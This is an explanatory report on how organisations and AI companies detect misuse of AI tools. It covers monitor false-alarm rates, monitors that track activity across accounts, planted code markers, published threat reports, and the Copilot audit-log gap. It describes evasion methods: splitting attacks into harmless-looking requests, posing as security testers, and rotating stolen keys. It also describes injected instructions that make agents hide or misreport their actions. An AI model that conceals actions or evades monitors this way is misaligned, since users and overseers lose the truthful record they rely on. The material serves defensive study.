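Asking the owner about each alert works if there are three such alerts a week. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. A detector can catch nearly every intrusion and still be useless if it wrongly flags even a small fraction of an enormous number of innocent events.

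Suppose an organisation has 1,000,000 AI sessions a month, of which 100 are malicious, and its detector catches 90 of those. If the detector also flags 1% of the 999,900 innocent sessions, it produces 9,999 false alarms, and fewer than one in a hundred of the 10,089 alerts is real. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% leaves about 100 false alarms, and nearly half of the alerts are then real.

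| False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true | Reading time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | About 1,680 hours |
| 0.01% | 90 | About 100 | 47% | About 32 hours |

At the higher rate, the organisation needs ten or eleven full-time reviewers, each of whom finds one real case in about 19 hours of reading. They are unlikely to stay alert. At the lower rate, one person can do the work in under a week and still have time to phone people.

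Half of the alerts are true when the false-positive rate is about equal to the share of all sessions that are both malicious and caught by the detector. Here that share is 0.01% times 90%, or 0.009%. Catching more of the malicious sessions would hardly help, because a detector that caught all 100 but still flagged 1% of innocent sessions would raise the share of true alerts only from 0.9% to 1.0%.

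Combining signals can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose there are 100 malicious sessions among a million innocent ones, and two detectors each catch 90% of the malicious sessions and flag 1% of the innocent ones. If their errors are independent and the team reviews only the sessions that both flag, it will review about 81 malicious sessions and 100 innocent ones. That is nine fewer malicious sessions than one detector would catch, but about 9,900 fewer false alarms.

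Detectors' mistakes are often related, though. The Codex session set off two different Sophos rules in about ten minutes over an ordinary installer. If the second detector also flags a fifth of the innocent sessions the first one flagged, about 2,000 false alarms remain and only 4% of the alerts are true. It is therefore best to combine signals that go wrong for different reasons. In the Nx attack, two such signals could have been that a package installer launched the AI tool and that the tool searched for credentials.

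Weak signals can also be useful without triggering their own alerts. Microsoft suggests using anomalies to raise or lower the severity of other alerts. For example, a first sign-in from an unfamiliar place would move an existing alert up the queue.

### Review by an AI model

An AI model can read a session much faster than an analyst and take its context into account, but reading everything is expensive. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) tested a cheaper method that uses simple rules to select what the model reads. They organised their logs into the three types of entry proposed in *AgentTrace*.

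Before the agent carries out an action, a "gate" of fixed rules checks that action and the ones before it. Some rules apply to a single action and others to a sequence, such as sensitive data coming in and a transfer going out. The action goes ahead unless it matches a rule, in which case an AI model uses the task, the recent log and a description of the rule to classify the action as benign, suspicious or malicious. After one "malicious" verdict or three "suspicious" ones, the system flags the run, blocks the action and stops the agent.

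Zhang and colleagues had a language model write the rules, starting from a single rule that sent every action with possible outside effects for review. Over five rounds, the model used missed attacks and false alarms from 80 practice runs to propose new rules and new instructions for the reviewer. The researchers kept a proposal only if it raised a score equal to the detection rate minus the false-positive rate and a small penalty for cost.

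The test data came from a public collection of recordings of four older AI models doing simulated office tasks. Other language models played the agent's colleagues, and some pressed it to do something unsafe. Zhang and colleagues used only recordings that an automatic check and an AI judge agreed were safe or agreed were unsafe, which removed the doubtful cases. The final test had 149 recordings, 81 of them unsafe.

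| Method | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs flagged | AI reviews per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI review of every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Gate with its original rule | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Gate after five rounds of changes | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

For a million runs like these, the gate would cut the reading from about 48 billion tokens to 15 billion. However, the gated version had a lower detection rate, missing ten unsafe runs that full review caught. In five of them, the reviewer never read the decisive action because the gate had let it through. In the other five, the reviewer saw the relevant actions but judged them too mildly.

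The accuracy figures are less reliable. The reviewer was Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Anthropic's safety filters sometimes blocked it from reading a log with harmful content. In one case, the word "silently" in a request for regular screenshots triggered the filter. Zhang and colleagues counted each block as a detection, and 14 of the gated system's 59 detections had no other basis. Without those 14, the detection rate could be as low as 55.6%. Treating a block as a warning is a sensible policy, but detections counted this way reflect Anthropic's filter more than the reviewer's judgement.

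The false-positive rate was also unstable. It was 5.9% on the final test but 24.2% on a separate set of 74 runs, partly because that set included innocent runs that were repeatedly judged "suspicious". Even at 5.9%, the organisation with a million sessions would get about 59,000 false alarms and 73 true ones, or one real case in about 800 alerts. Everyday office work would probably set off fewer false alarms than tasks designed to tempt an agent into trouble, but this test was too small to show a rate anywhere near 0.01%. It had only 68 safe runs, so a single false alarm would mean a rate of 1.5%. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below 0.01%, a tester would need about 30,000 innocent sessions without a false alarm.

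Zhang and colleagues also simulated two attacks on groups of agents, one to obtain a secret key and one to destroy a data store. The gated system caught all 20 attack runs, flagged none of the 20 innocent ones, and used more than 80% fewer tokens than full review. The researchers acknowledge that a better test would include innocent runs with legitimate sensitive operations and attackers with more careful cover stories, which are the cases that matter most for covert misuse.

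### Intent and split tasks

Even a better reviewer would have trouble judging intent. Companies pay security testers to break into their systems, and a tester may ask an AI tool for the same help as a criminal would. The tester has permission, but it is usually recorded in a contract or a work order, not in the session. An employer can look up that record, while an AI company usually has only the user's word that the work is authorized.

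Researchers who test detectors have to decide for themselves what counts as misuse. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) used exercises from hacking competitions as their examples of misuse and instructed their monitors to treat them as forbidden. Another policy would have counted the same sessions as students practising, and the researchers add that they aren't claiming AI tools should refuse such exercises.

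An attacker can also hide the purpose of a task by splitting it into requests that look harmless. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) gives the example of people who got remote jobs under false identities. They asked an AI model for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as thousands of honest applicants do. No filter could have spotted the fraud in any one of those requests, because the evidence was in the pattern across many users.

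Current AI monitors can usually detect that something is wrong when all the pieces of a misuse attempt are in one session. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, built about 6,200 artificial agent sessions. Some contained split tasks, some contained prompt injections, and others were innocent or ended with the model refusing. They scored monitors on a scale where 1 means perfect separation of harmful from innocent sessions and 0.5 is no better than chance.

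A monitor that read the whole conversation and judged what the user was trying to do scored 0.96 on split tasks but only 0.52 on prompt injection. When it judged the agent's latest action instead, it scored 0.95 on split tasks and 0.99 on prompt injection. This is a good reason for security teams to log tool calls as well as prompts, since a prompt injection leaves the user's own request looking innocent.

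The action-based monitor caught 94% of the split tasks, but its false-positive rate was as high as 10%, which would mean about 100,000 false alarms in a million sessions. It also tended to raise its first flag too early. Pramod and colleagues counted a flag as well timed if it came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the attacker's goal. Even the best monitor's flags were well timed in only half of the split tasks. Early flags are a serious fault in a system that blocks people automatically, but they matter less to an analyst who reads the log the next day, because they still identify the right session.

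The monitors also flagged many sessions in which the AI model had refused to take the first harmful step. With most models, the action-based monitors flagged between 28% and 48% of these sessions. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false alarms because no harm followed. A security team might disagree and want to know which employee had attempted the misuse.

### Misuse spread over several accounts

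Brown and colleagues found that a monitor that reads one conversation at a time caught nearly every attack split up within a single conversation, but only about a fifth of those spread over different accounts.

A second monitor tracks requests across accounts. It scores each new request for suspicion and groups it with similar requests from other users, keeping the most suspicious examples in each group. When a request looks suspicious on its own, or when a group has collected enough moderately suspicious ones, a language model reads the group's examples together and decides whether they belong to one attack. About 99% of requests never reach this last step, so most users notice no delay.

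With ten innocent conversations for every malicious one, this monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 2.4% to 3.1%. The ordinary monitor caught 75% at a similar false-positive rate. With a hundred innocent conversations for every malicious one, the new monitor caught 66% and the ordinary one 55%, at a false-positive rate of about 1.5%. The new monitor also detected attacks around 30% earlier.

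Six people with full access to the monitor's workings then spent two months trying to get past it. They found weaknesses that Brown and colleagues used to improve the design. The monitor also caught attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, which it wasn't built to do. People who make these attempts tend to reuse their wording under new accounts, so the monitor put their attempts in the same group.

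The improvement was modest, and it shrank as innocent traffic grew. The example with a million sessions has about 10,000 innocent sessions for each malicious one, a far higher ratio than any in this test. An employer would also miss any accounts the attacker had bought elsewhere, because only the AI company can see those.

Even the AI company may not be able to connect the requests that make up a split task. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proved that when an attacker can keep trying under identities that nobody can connect, no monitor that relies on the requests alone can reliably stop a split task while blocking few innocent users. Defenders then need other evidence or obstacles, such as verified identities, a cost for opening new accounts, or control over how people use the answers.

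### Planted markers

Markers avoid the problem of intent because they detect particular material instead of suspicious behaviour. *Husn Canaries* (Hussein and Samy, 2025) proposes such a system for software code. The security company IOActive, where Hussein and Samy work, released the proposal in January 2026. "Husn" is Arabic for fortress, and a "canary" is a planted item that gives a warning when somebody disturbs it.

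An organisation first chooses patterns in its code that hardly anyone would notice. These can be real function names or error messages that nobody else uses, or dummy code added for the purpose. It registers the patterns with a central service. Whenever a participating AI company receives code from a user, it sends the code, or digital fingerprints made from it, to that service. If a pattern matches, the service looks up the organisation's instructions, which may be to allow the session and notify the organisation, hold the session for approval, or block it. The organisation gets an alert with the time, the file and a coded identifier for the user's workspace.

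The alert doesn't name the user, but it can show a company that its code has been stolen, even if the thief is using a private account at home. The company's own logs couldn't show this. A random string that exists nowhere else should also produce very few false alarms, perhaps below the 0.01% in the example. Ordinary function names are less reliable, and two companies may register patterns that overlap. Employees who are allowed to use AI on the code would also set off alerts. Hussein and Samy therefore recommend starting with notifications and blocking only on patterns that have proved accurate.

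On a demonstration project, their prototype raised alerts soon after Claude Code read the files. This shows that the matching works, but they report no detection or false-alarm rates. The prototype also ran as a tool server connected to Claude Code, whereas the proposal depends on checks inside the AI company's own systems, where the user can't switch them off.

The biggest obstacle is that AI companies have to agree to pass customers' code, or fingerprints of it, to an outside service. An organisation could run the same check at its own gateway without their agreement, but it would learn nothing about thieves elsewhere. Markers also fail if the user submits only a fragment of code that contains none of them, or runs a model on their own machine. They protect only the material that contains them, so an employee who used the company's AI tool to write fraudulent emails from scratch would not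 set one off.

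## What have AI companies found in their own usage records?

AI companies have used their usage records to uncover spying, propaganda and data theft by customers and by people using keys stolen from customers. Their published reports are the best public evidence that usage logs can expose people who are trying to hide. The evidence is selective, because each company decides which cases to publish and how much to explain.

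### What only the AI company can see

Unlike an employer or the victim of a break-in, an AI company can search across all its customers' accounts, except for conversations under zero data retention. It has the prompts and answers, sign-up details such as a phone number and payment card, and the internet addresses people connect from.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes about 70 news websites that looked like independent local newsrooms. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and took different political sides in different countries. They shared hosting, which let investigators link them all to a single Claude account and trace it to a French advertising agency.

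Users can also reveal in their prompts what they have otherwise tried to hide. People working for Iranian state propaganda bodies registered three Claude accounts with foreign phone numbers and connected through VPNs, which hide a user's real internet address. According to Anthropic, they then repeatedly named their locations, institutions and roles in their conversations with Claude.

### From an alarm to an investigation

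Companies first screen usage with automated classifiers, which are models trained to score a request, an answer or a whole conversation for signs of a particular kind of misuse, such as writing malware. A classifier needs little enough computing power to run on most traffic, and the company can set it to block an exchange or only flag it. Many flags will be false, so a flag alone is poor grounds for a ban.

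Companies also want to find misuse that they haven't trained a classifier to recognise, preferably without staff reading private conversations. In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system for doing this. A model summarises each conversation without personal details, the system groups similar summaries, and analysts browse the groups. Clio exposed a network of automated accounts that were writing spam to push websites up search results. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts' prompts all had a similar structure. Clio also revealed false alarms from a classifier, which had flagged job seekers for asking about their own CVs.

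Human investigators start with a suspicious account, look for others connected to it and try to establish who is behind them. AI now does much of the reading for them. At an OpenAI event, two of the company's investigators, Ben Nimmo and Albert Zhang, described using Codex and AI agents to identify suspicious patterns. Companies then use the investigators' findings to update their classifiers. Anthropic, for example, analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and updated its classifiers to detect the users it considered most dangerous.

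AI companies sometimes get their first clue to misuse from outside. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russia's Wagner group. Lautman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that the project had found invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions tied to a man who coordinated Russian influence work in that country. Anthropic presumably had its own record of the payments, but such a record is of little use until someone knows which name to look for.

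### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Its November report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), says the group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

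The operators had built a program that split each break-in into small technical tasks and passed them to copies of Claude Code. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. This hid them long enough to launch the campaign, but the sustained attack eventually triggered detection. Anthropic doesn't say which detector flagged the attack or when the attack started, so it's unclear from this case whether detection took days or months.

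The investigation lasted ten days, and Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them. At the peak, the accounts made thousands of requests, at several operations per second, which is too fast for a person to type. Anthropic estimated from the pace and volume that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The operators also put in far more data than they got back as text, which suggested that Claude was analysing stolen information rather than writing explanations for someone to read. Both inferences rest largely on metadata, much of which an ordinary account log also contains.

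The content of the sessions also showed the individual steps. In one example of a database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours, logging in with stolen credentials, copying the data and sorting it by its value to a spy. A human operator spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the findings and approving what to take.

The transcripts didn't reliably show what had happened on the victims' networks, though, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work. Anthropic says it validated the successful intrusions but doesn't say how. It also had evidence that the group gave other teams its access to the networks for longer operations. Those teams' work wouldn't appear in Anthropic's records unless they used Claude too.

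Outsiders can check little of this because the published account gives no evidence for blaming China and does not list internet addresses or files that other organisations could look for in their own logs. Anthropic did publish such lists with several of its 2026 cases.

### The false fronts of 2026

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, about two influence campaigns, one run from Russia and the other apparently from Iran. In *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, Antoniuk (2026) reports that both groups reached ChatGPT through VPNs, but she doesn't say what first made OpenAI suspicious. VPN use would have been a weak clue, since plenty of honest people use VPNs.

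The Russian group controlled a research centre in Latin America through an invented woman called Mia Clark. The centre's local employees did original research and apparently did not know who they were working for. Most of the campaign aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, and some of it aimed to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia.

ChatGPT had a fairly small part in this. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used it to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI didn't see them use it to create campaign material, although they did produce some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.

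The reports to the superior were valuable to investigators because they covered work done without ChatGPT. In one, the operators claimed that in May 2026 they had written to schools in Lima from a fake education authority address, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, some of which included a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

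The operators had reason to exaggerate when writing to their boss, however, and Lautman notes that they inflated some successes and took credit for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI could confirm the newspaper stories, but the claim that some schools held the events and sent back photographs comes from the operators themselves. The operators also repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology, an influence network that grew out of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin's operations, and claimed some of its activities as their own. OpenAI couldn't determine whether the operators belonged to that network.

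The Iranian group invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write pitches to editors. Antoniuk reports that OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under those names in about a dozen outlets, published over about fifteen months, from July 2025 to October 2026. These dates don't show when the group started using ChatGPT or how long OpenAI took to notice.

Other platforms supplied some of the evidence against the fake journalists. One was supposedly an American freelance writer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that Instagram's public data placed his account in Iran, and that X's data showed a connection through a West Asian version of its Android app. OpenAI thought the campaign looked like the work of a firm for hire but couldn't identify the firm.

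OpenAI also tried to measure how widely the campaigns' content had spread. It rated the Russian campaign 5 on a six-point scale, its highest rating so far for an operation it had disrupted. A high rating doesn't show that the content changed anyone's mind.

### A month on stolen keys

Of Anthropic's other 2026 cases, the most informative about LLMjacking is a campaign that spring against European political parties, news media and think tanks. The attacker, a single French-speaking activist, searched publicly available software for secret keys that Anthropic's customers had left exposed, and ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. Anthropic reports that the attacker rotated between the keys, so the requests blended in with the customers' own.

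Each key's owner could at best have noticed some extra usage under its own name, but Anthropic could see the same project continue from one customer's key to the next. It identified 42 targets and found that the attacker had gained internal access to at least 14. The attacker had also used Claude to build a search engine that let anyone search by name for people affiliated with a political movement. The search engine combined data from these break-ins with tens of millions of rows from older leaks. Anthropic's estimate of the amount stolen was much less exact, at 12 to 26 gigabytes, perhaps because many of the files never passed through Claude.

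Anthropic doesn't say how the attacker was discovered. In another of its cases, criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Three weeks or a month is a long time for a stolen key to keep working. But the key's owner may see only the amount of usage, and the AI company may not know what usage is normal for that customer.

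### SesameOp

An AI company's records can also help when nobody has used a model. SesameOp is the malware from MITRE's catalogue that received its commands through an OpenAI service. Microsoft found it in July 2025 while investigating a break-in and published its analysis that November.

The service was the Assistants API, which developers used to build AI assistants and which could store messages between sessions. The intruder left an encrypted command in an OpenAI account. SesameOp, the malware on the victim's machine, retrieved the command, ran it and left the encrypted result in the same account.

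The victim's network log would have shown a connection to OpenAI, much like those from any program with a ChatGPT feature. A connection to an unknown server abroad might have looked suspicious, but a company that uses AI can't investigate every call to a major AI provider. The messages were encrypted separately from the connection, so even decrypting the traffic at a gateway would have revealed only unreadable text. The victim's best clue would have been an endpoint record of which program was contacting OpenAI.

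OpenAI's classifiers would have had little to detect either, because there was no harmful request. After Microsoft found the malware and shared what it knew, OpenAI used its account records to identify a key and an account that the intruder had probably used, and disabled both. It also established that the account had made only a limited number of calls and had not used any of OpenAI's models, which the victim could not have learned from its own logs.

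In principle, the AI company can also use such records to look up when the account was first active and which addresses connected to it. Some of those addresses could belong to the intruder, and others to victims who don't yet know they have the malware.

### What the published cases leave out

The published cases are a poor guide to misuse in general. Anthropic says its September report covers the most notable and novel cases it has identified, not typical ones. Cases that no company detected are missing, and they probably include the most careful misusers. Companies also benefit from publishing their successes, since stopping a spy ring makes a company look vigilant and its model look powerful.

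AI companies are often vague about how they discovered a case. In the September report, Anthropic credits an outside tip for the discovery at the radio station, but for five other influence operations it mentions only internal detections or investigations. Companies have good reason to be vague, since a precise account would help the next group avoid detection. But outsiders then can't tell how much of the detection was due to automatic monitoring and how much to the misusers' carelessness.

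Few cases include enough dates to work out how long detection took, but the network of 70 news sites allows a partial estimate. Most of its fake social media accounts dated from June and July 2025. On 11 September the sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of one another, which Anthropic cites as a sign of coordination. The September report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so the network apparently kept its Claude account for at least eleven more weeks. Anthropic describes this as an early disruption because the sites had not yet built a real audience, although the operation had apparently lasted for months.

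Figures on errors are harder to find than figures on bans. The 832 accounts in Anthropic's analysis amount to about 16 a week. Calculating a false-positive rate would also require the number of innocent users the same safeguards flagged, and calculating a detection rate would require the number of misusers they missed. Successful appeals would give only a minimum for wrongful bans, because some innocent users switch to another company instead of appealing. Appeals wouldn't help count missed cases, because only banned users appeal.

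### Bans, warnings and returning users

Once investigators are confident, the company usually bans the accounts and adjusts its detectors to catch similar behaviour. In the espionage case, Anthropic also notified affected organisations, the authorities and industry partners. The warnings may well have mattered more than the bans, because a victim may not know that anyone has broken in. OpenAI shared information on both October campaigns with the authorities, according to Bot Mutiny.

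Sharing also allows other companies to act on the parts of an operation that they host. Anthropic published a sample of the 70 news sites' web addresses and matching X accounts, along with a technical identifier that the sites shared. When a key is stolen, closing the account would punish its rightful owner. The AI company instead has to disable the key and tell the owner, who then has to find out where it leaked.

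A ban may only interrupt a determined user. One person in Bangladesh produced fake political news with an automated program and rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid limits and detection. Anthropic banned the accounts but expects the person to open new ones, so it built detectors based on the operation's behavior. OpenAI (2025) found an operation promoting a news brand in Africa alongside advertisements for Russian companies, a mixture consistent with activity it had reported the year before.

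Banned users can also buy access elsewhere, and many never depended on a single company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) warned that misuse is seldom limited to one platform, and not always to one AI model. In one example, a Chinese influence operator asked ChatGPT for help with a campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI found only one account belonging to the agency involved. Documents the user had uploaded pointed to a much larger effort, with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake social media accounts and Chinese AI models that the agency ran itself, so closing the ChatGPT account can't have slowed it much.

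Banning a user quickly also has a drawback, because the company can no longer see what that person does next. ChatGPT refused to help with the campaign against Takaichi, but the user came back several weeks later with prompts that showed OpenAI the campaign had gone ahead anyway.

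## What happens to the record when an AI tool is told not to report what it did?

A person can try to hide misuse of an AI tool with a suppressed-reporting prompt, which is an instruction not to mention, cite or record something the tool does. An employee might type one into the company's assistant to hide a search from the employer. An outsider might plant one in a web page or email that someone else's agent will read, so that the agent hides its actions from its user.

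Telling an AI model not to report its actions can, by itself, change only what the model writes, so the effect on a record of those actions depends on whether the model or another program writes it.

### The technique in MITRE's catalogue

MITRE's *AI Agent* (ATLAS entry AML.T0108) describes how an outside attacker can take over an agent already running on the victim's machine and use it for command and control, which means sending orders to the machine and getting results back. Agents suit this because many can run commands and reach the internet. The attacker takes control through prompt injection and may keep it by altering the agent's settings or memory. MITRE adds that the attacker may tell the agent not to report its actions to the user.

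In May 2026, PromptRiskDB's *AI Agent*, a web page that reproduces the ATLAS entry, listed one case study, a demonstration from that February by researchers at the security company HiddenLayer. They showed that a web page could make OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers, silently run a malicious script. The script added to the agent's standing instructions, so an attacker could keep sending it commands.

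In May the entry listed no defences. By the July 2026 release, MITRE had linked one, guardrails, which are filters that can block malicious instructions and unsafe tool requests. It had not linked its entry on AI telemetry logging. This is odd, because an agent that has agreed not to report its actions still has to make the tool calls that the logging entry advises organisations to log.

### Three accounts of one action

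*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopping agent whose user asks it to post a five-star review. An existing review contains a planted instruction, disguised as a change in the shop's policy, to post a one-star review instead and assure the user that the five-star review was posted.

If the agent obeys the planted instruction, the user reads that everything went as planned. The model writes that message itself, so the instruction can change it completely.

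If the user's employer also keeps a log, and the software fills it in from the agent's closing message, the log will contain a five-star review too. A manager who compares the two will find that they agree, but only because the log was copied from the message. The same weakness can affect any log that takes its list of actions or sources from the model's answer.

The shop's database, however, contains a one-star review. To post it, the model had to send a tool call to another program, which could log the call before carrying it out. Telling the model not to report the review doesn't affect that program or the shop's database.

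Some logs mix these kinds of evidence. In an *AgentTrace* log, a model that obeys the planted instruction could leave the one-star review out of its reasoning, or give an innocent explanation for it, but the wrapper around the function would still record the call. In a Claude Code transcript, an investigator can compare the answers with the tool calls and look for actions the answers omit.

An attacker can also tell an agent to delete a log or to work through a tool that nobody monitors. Unlike staying silent, either would require the agent to have the necessary permissions. Another program could record the deletion, provided that it keeps its log where the agent can't alter it.

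### How often agents hide an injected action

The best measurements come from a public contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran with several AI companies and the British and American AI security institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by planting instructions in material that an agent would read. The 41 scenarios covered agents that used tools such as email, wrote code or operated a computer screen. The contestants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, whose names were hidden from them.

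In most scenarios, an attempt had to pass two checks. A program compared the agent's actions with the harmful action the contestant was supposed to cause. An AI judge then scored the agent's visible answer for concealment and sometimes also for whether it misled the user about what the agent had done. Contestants passed both checks 8,648 times, or in about 3.2% of attempts.

The results for four of the models show how the two checks combine. The Claude figures in the first column are approximate because they come from dividing the overall success rate by the share that passed the judge.

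| Model | Agent carried out the harmful action | Share of those in which the answer also passed | Success on both counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | About 16% | About 53% | 8.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | About 3% | 41.9% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 3% | 37.1% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 2% | 23.7% | 0.5% |

Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 17 times as often as attacks on Claude Opus 4.5. Most of that difference arose because Gemini carried out the action about eight times as often. When it did, its answer passed the judge only a little more than twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues found no consistent link across the models between resisting an injection and disclosing one. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was harder to hijack than the older Nova 1 Premier, but when contestants did hijack it, its answers passed more often (37.8% against 33.2%).

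A security team can therefore learn little from a model's low rate of successful attacks about whether users will notice the attacks that succeed. Even the most resistant model in the contest gave the user an answer with no useful warning in about a quarter of the cases where it took a harmful action.

These percentages only approximate how often a user would be fooled. In one coding scenario, an answer could pass if the agent told the user about a destructive command but presented it as routine maintenance. The user would know about the command but not that it was harmful or that an outsider had asked for it. Conversely, the judge could fail an answer for a slightly hesitant tone that a busy user might overlook.

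The contest also favoured the attackers. They could read the conversation up to that point, knew which action they had to cause, and were competing for prizes that required concealment. The organisers asked for the companies' extra safety filters to be off, and most of the models ran without step-by-step reasoning. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the success rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, in which the attacker has only one chance to plant an instruction. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

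Contestants explicitly asked for silent or hidden action in about 119,000 attempts, or 44% of the total. These attempts succeeded 3.0% of the time, slightly less than the 3.2% for all attempts. Most attempts combined several tactics, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of asking for silence, but it gives no sign that asking helped much. Agents may often leave an injected action out of their closing message even without being asked, because that message is about the task the user gave them.

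In a much smaller set of tests, *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) reports only one successful attack on the leading models it covers. The agent sent out the data that the attacker wanted and told its user only that the original task had succeeded. One case is too few to estimate how often this happens. The paper also shows how easily testing errors can distort success rates. A previously reported rate of 62.8% against a small Meta model fell to zero after corrections to the test software. In many of the original tests, the planted instruction had never reached the model.

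### The Copilot audit defect

A user's instruction can also affect the employer's log. Until August 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot responded to some requests by summarizing a file but leaving the file out of its audit record. The requests were in ordinary language and needed no technical skill.

According to heise's *AI assistant*, Michael Bargury, the chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had described the problem a year earlier, in a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. From then on, anyone who had heard the talk could have used the method, and Microsoft's customers had no fix.

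Zack Korman, who works at the security company Pistachio, came across it independently on 4 July 2025. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, he explains that he was using Copilot to generate log entries for testing a product when he happened to notice that some were unreliable. He then found that he could cause the gap on purpose with any file, including files he had never opened through Copilot.

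The accidental cases matter because they mean the gap also affected people who had nothing to hide. Korman couldn't provide a screenshot of one because Copilot had shortened his chat history. His account is still plausible, since an honest user might make the requests that caused the gap.

Korman doesn't give a technical cause. The behaviour suggests that the list of files depended on how Copilot put its answer together, when it should have depended only on which files Copilot had opened.

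He reported the problem to Microsoft at once. By 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed, although Microsoft's tracking page still listed the report as one its engineers were trying to reproduce. On 2 August Microsoft told him that the full fix would arrive on 17 August and that he could publish his findings the next day.

#### Microsoft's decision not to tell customers

Korman asked for a CVE number, which identifies a flaw in the public catalogue that security teams follow. Microsoft first replied that it issues these numbers when customers have to act to protect themselves, and that it would install this fix automatically. Korman pointed out that this wasn't Microsoft's published policy. According to heise, Microsoft had promised in 2024 to issue numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers didn't have to do anything.

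Microsoft then gave a different reason, that it had rated the flaw "important" and not "critical". Korman accepts that this fits the policy, though he disagrees with the policy. On 14 August Microsoft told him that it had no plans to disclose the problem to customers. The reasons he reports concern only the CVE number, and he gives none for the decision not to notify anyone.

Microsoft's fix only made later records complete. Customers didn't have to install anything, as Microsoft said, but they still had a year or more of old records that might be missing files. A hospital that used the log to show who had seen patients' data, for example, might have wanted to warn its auditors or look for other evidence while it still existed, but it could do neither if it didn't know about the defect.

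#### A test of the fix

Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* reports an independent test in which the author asked Copilot for a summary in a way that should have triggered the old defect. The new audit record included the files that Copilot had used. The copy of the exchange in the author's mailbox also listed files, apparently because of a recent change by Microsoft.

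This is good evidence that the fix worked for the reported problem, but it was one test in one organisation and can't rule out other requests that have the same effect. Two of the logging gaps that Datadog found in Copilot Studio came back after Microsoft had fixed them, which is a reason for caution.

### What silence does to an investigation

Security teams often learn about an incident from a user who notices something strange. A prompt that tells an AI tool not to report what it did can remove that warning. In another of the contest's scenarios, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails, and a fake marketing email tells the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looks normal, so the user has no reason to alert anyone. When the deadline passes, they may assume they overlooked the message.

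Most agent programs let users look through the history of tool calls. Dziemian and colleagues consider these histories too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. A short list of consequential actions, such as messages sent, files deleted and reviews posted, would be easier to read. The program that carries out the tool calls would have to produce the list, because a list written by the model could omit the same things its answer omits.

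A defect in the log causes a different problem, because investigators use logs to clear people as well as to catch them. Suppose an employer suspects that a departing salesman used Copilot to read a confidential customer list. Other evidence puts the chance at 50%, and the audit log has no record of Copilot opening the file. The meaning of that missing entry depends on how often the log misses a read:

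- If the log never misses one, the salesman didn't use Copilot to read the list.
- If the log misses one read in five at random, the chance that he did falls to about 17%.
- If he knew how to keep a file out of the log, the missing entry tells the employer nothing, and the chance remains 50%.

The entry could be missing for two reasons. There is a 10% chance that he read the list and the log failed to record it (50% × 20%), and a 50% chance that he never read it. The first is one sixth of the 60% total, or about 17%.

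A missing entry is therefore weaker evidence that the tool did not access a file if entries can be lost by accident, and it may be no evidence at all if people can suppress them on purpose. The people most likely to suppress entries are also the ones an investigator most needs to find. The entries that do exist are still useful, since the Copilot defect left files out and nobody has reported that it added false ones.

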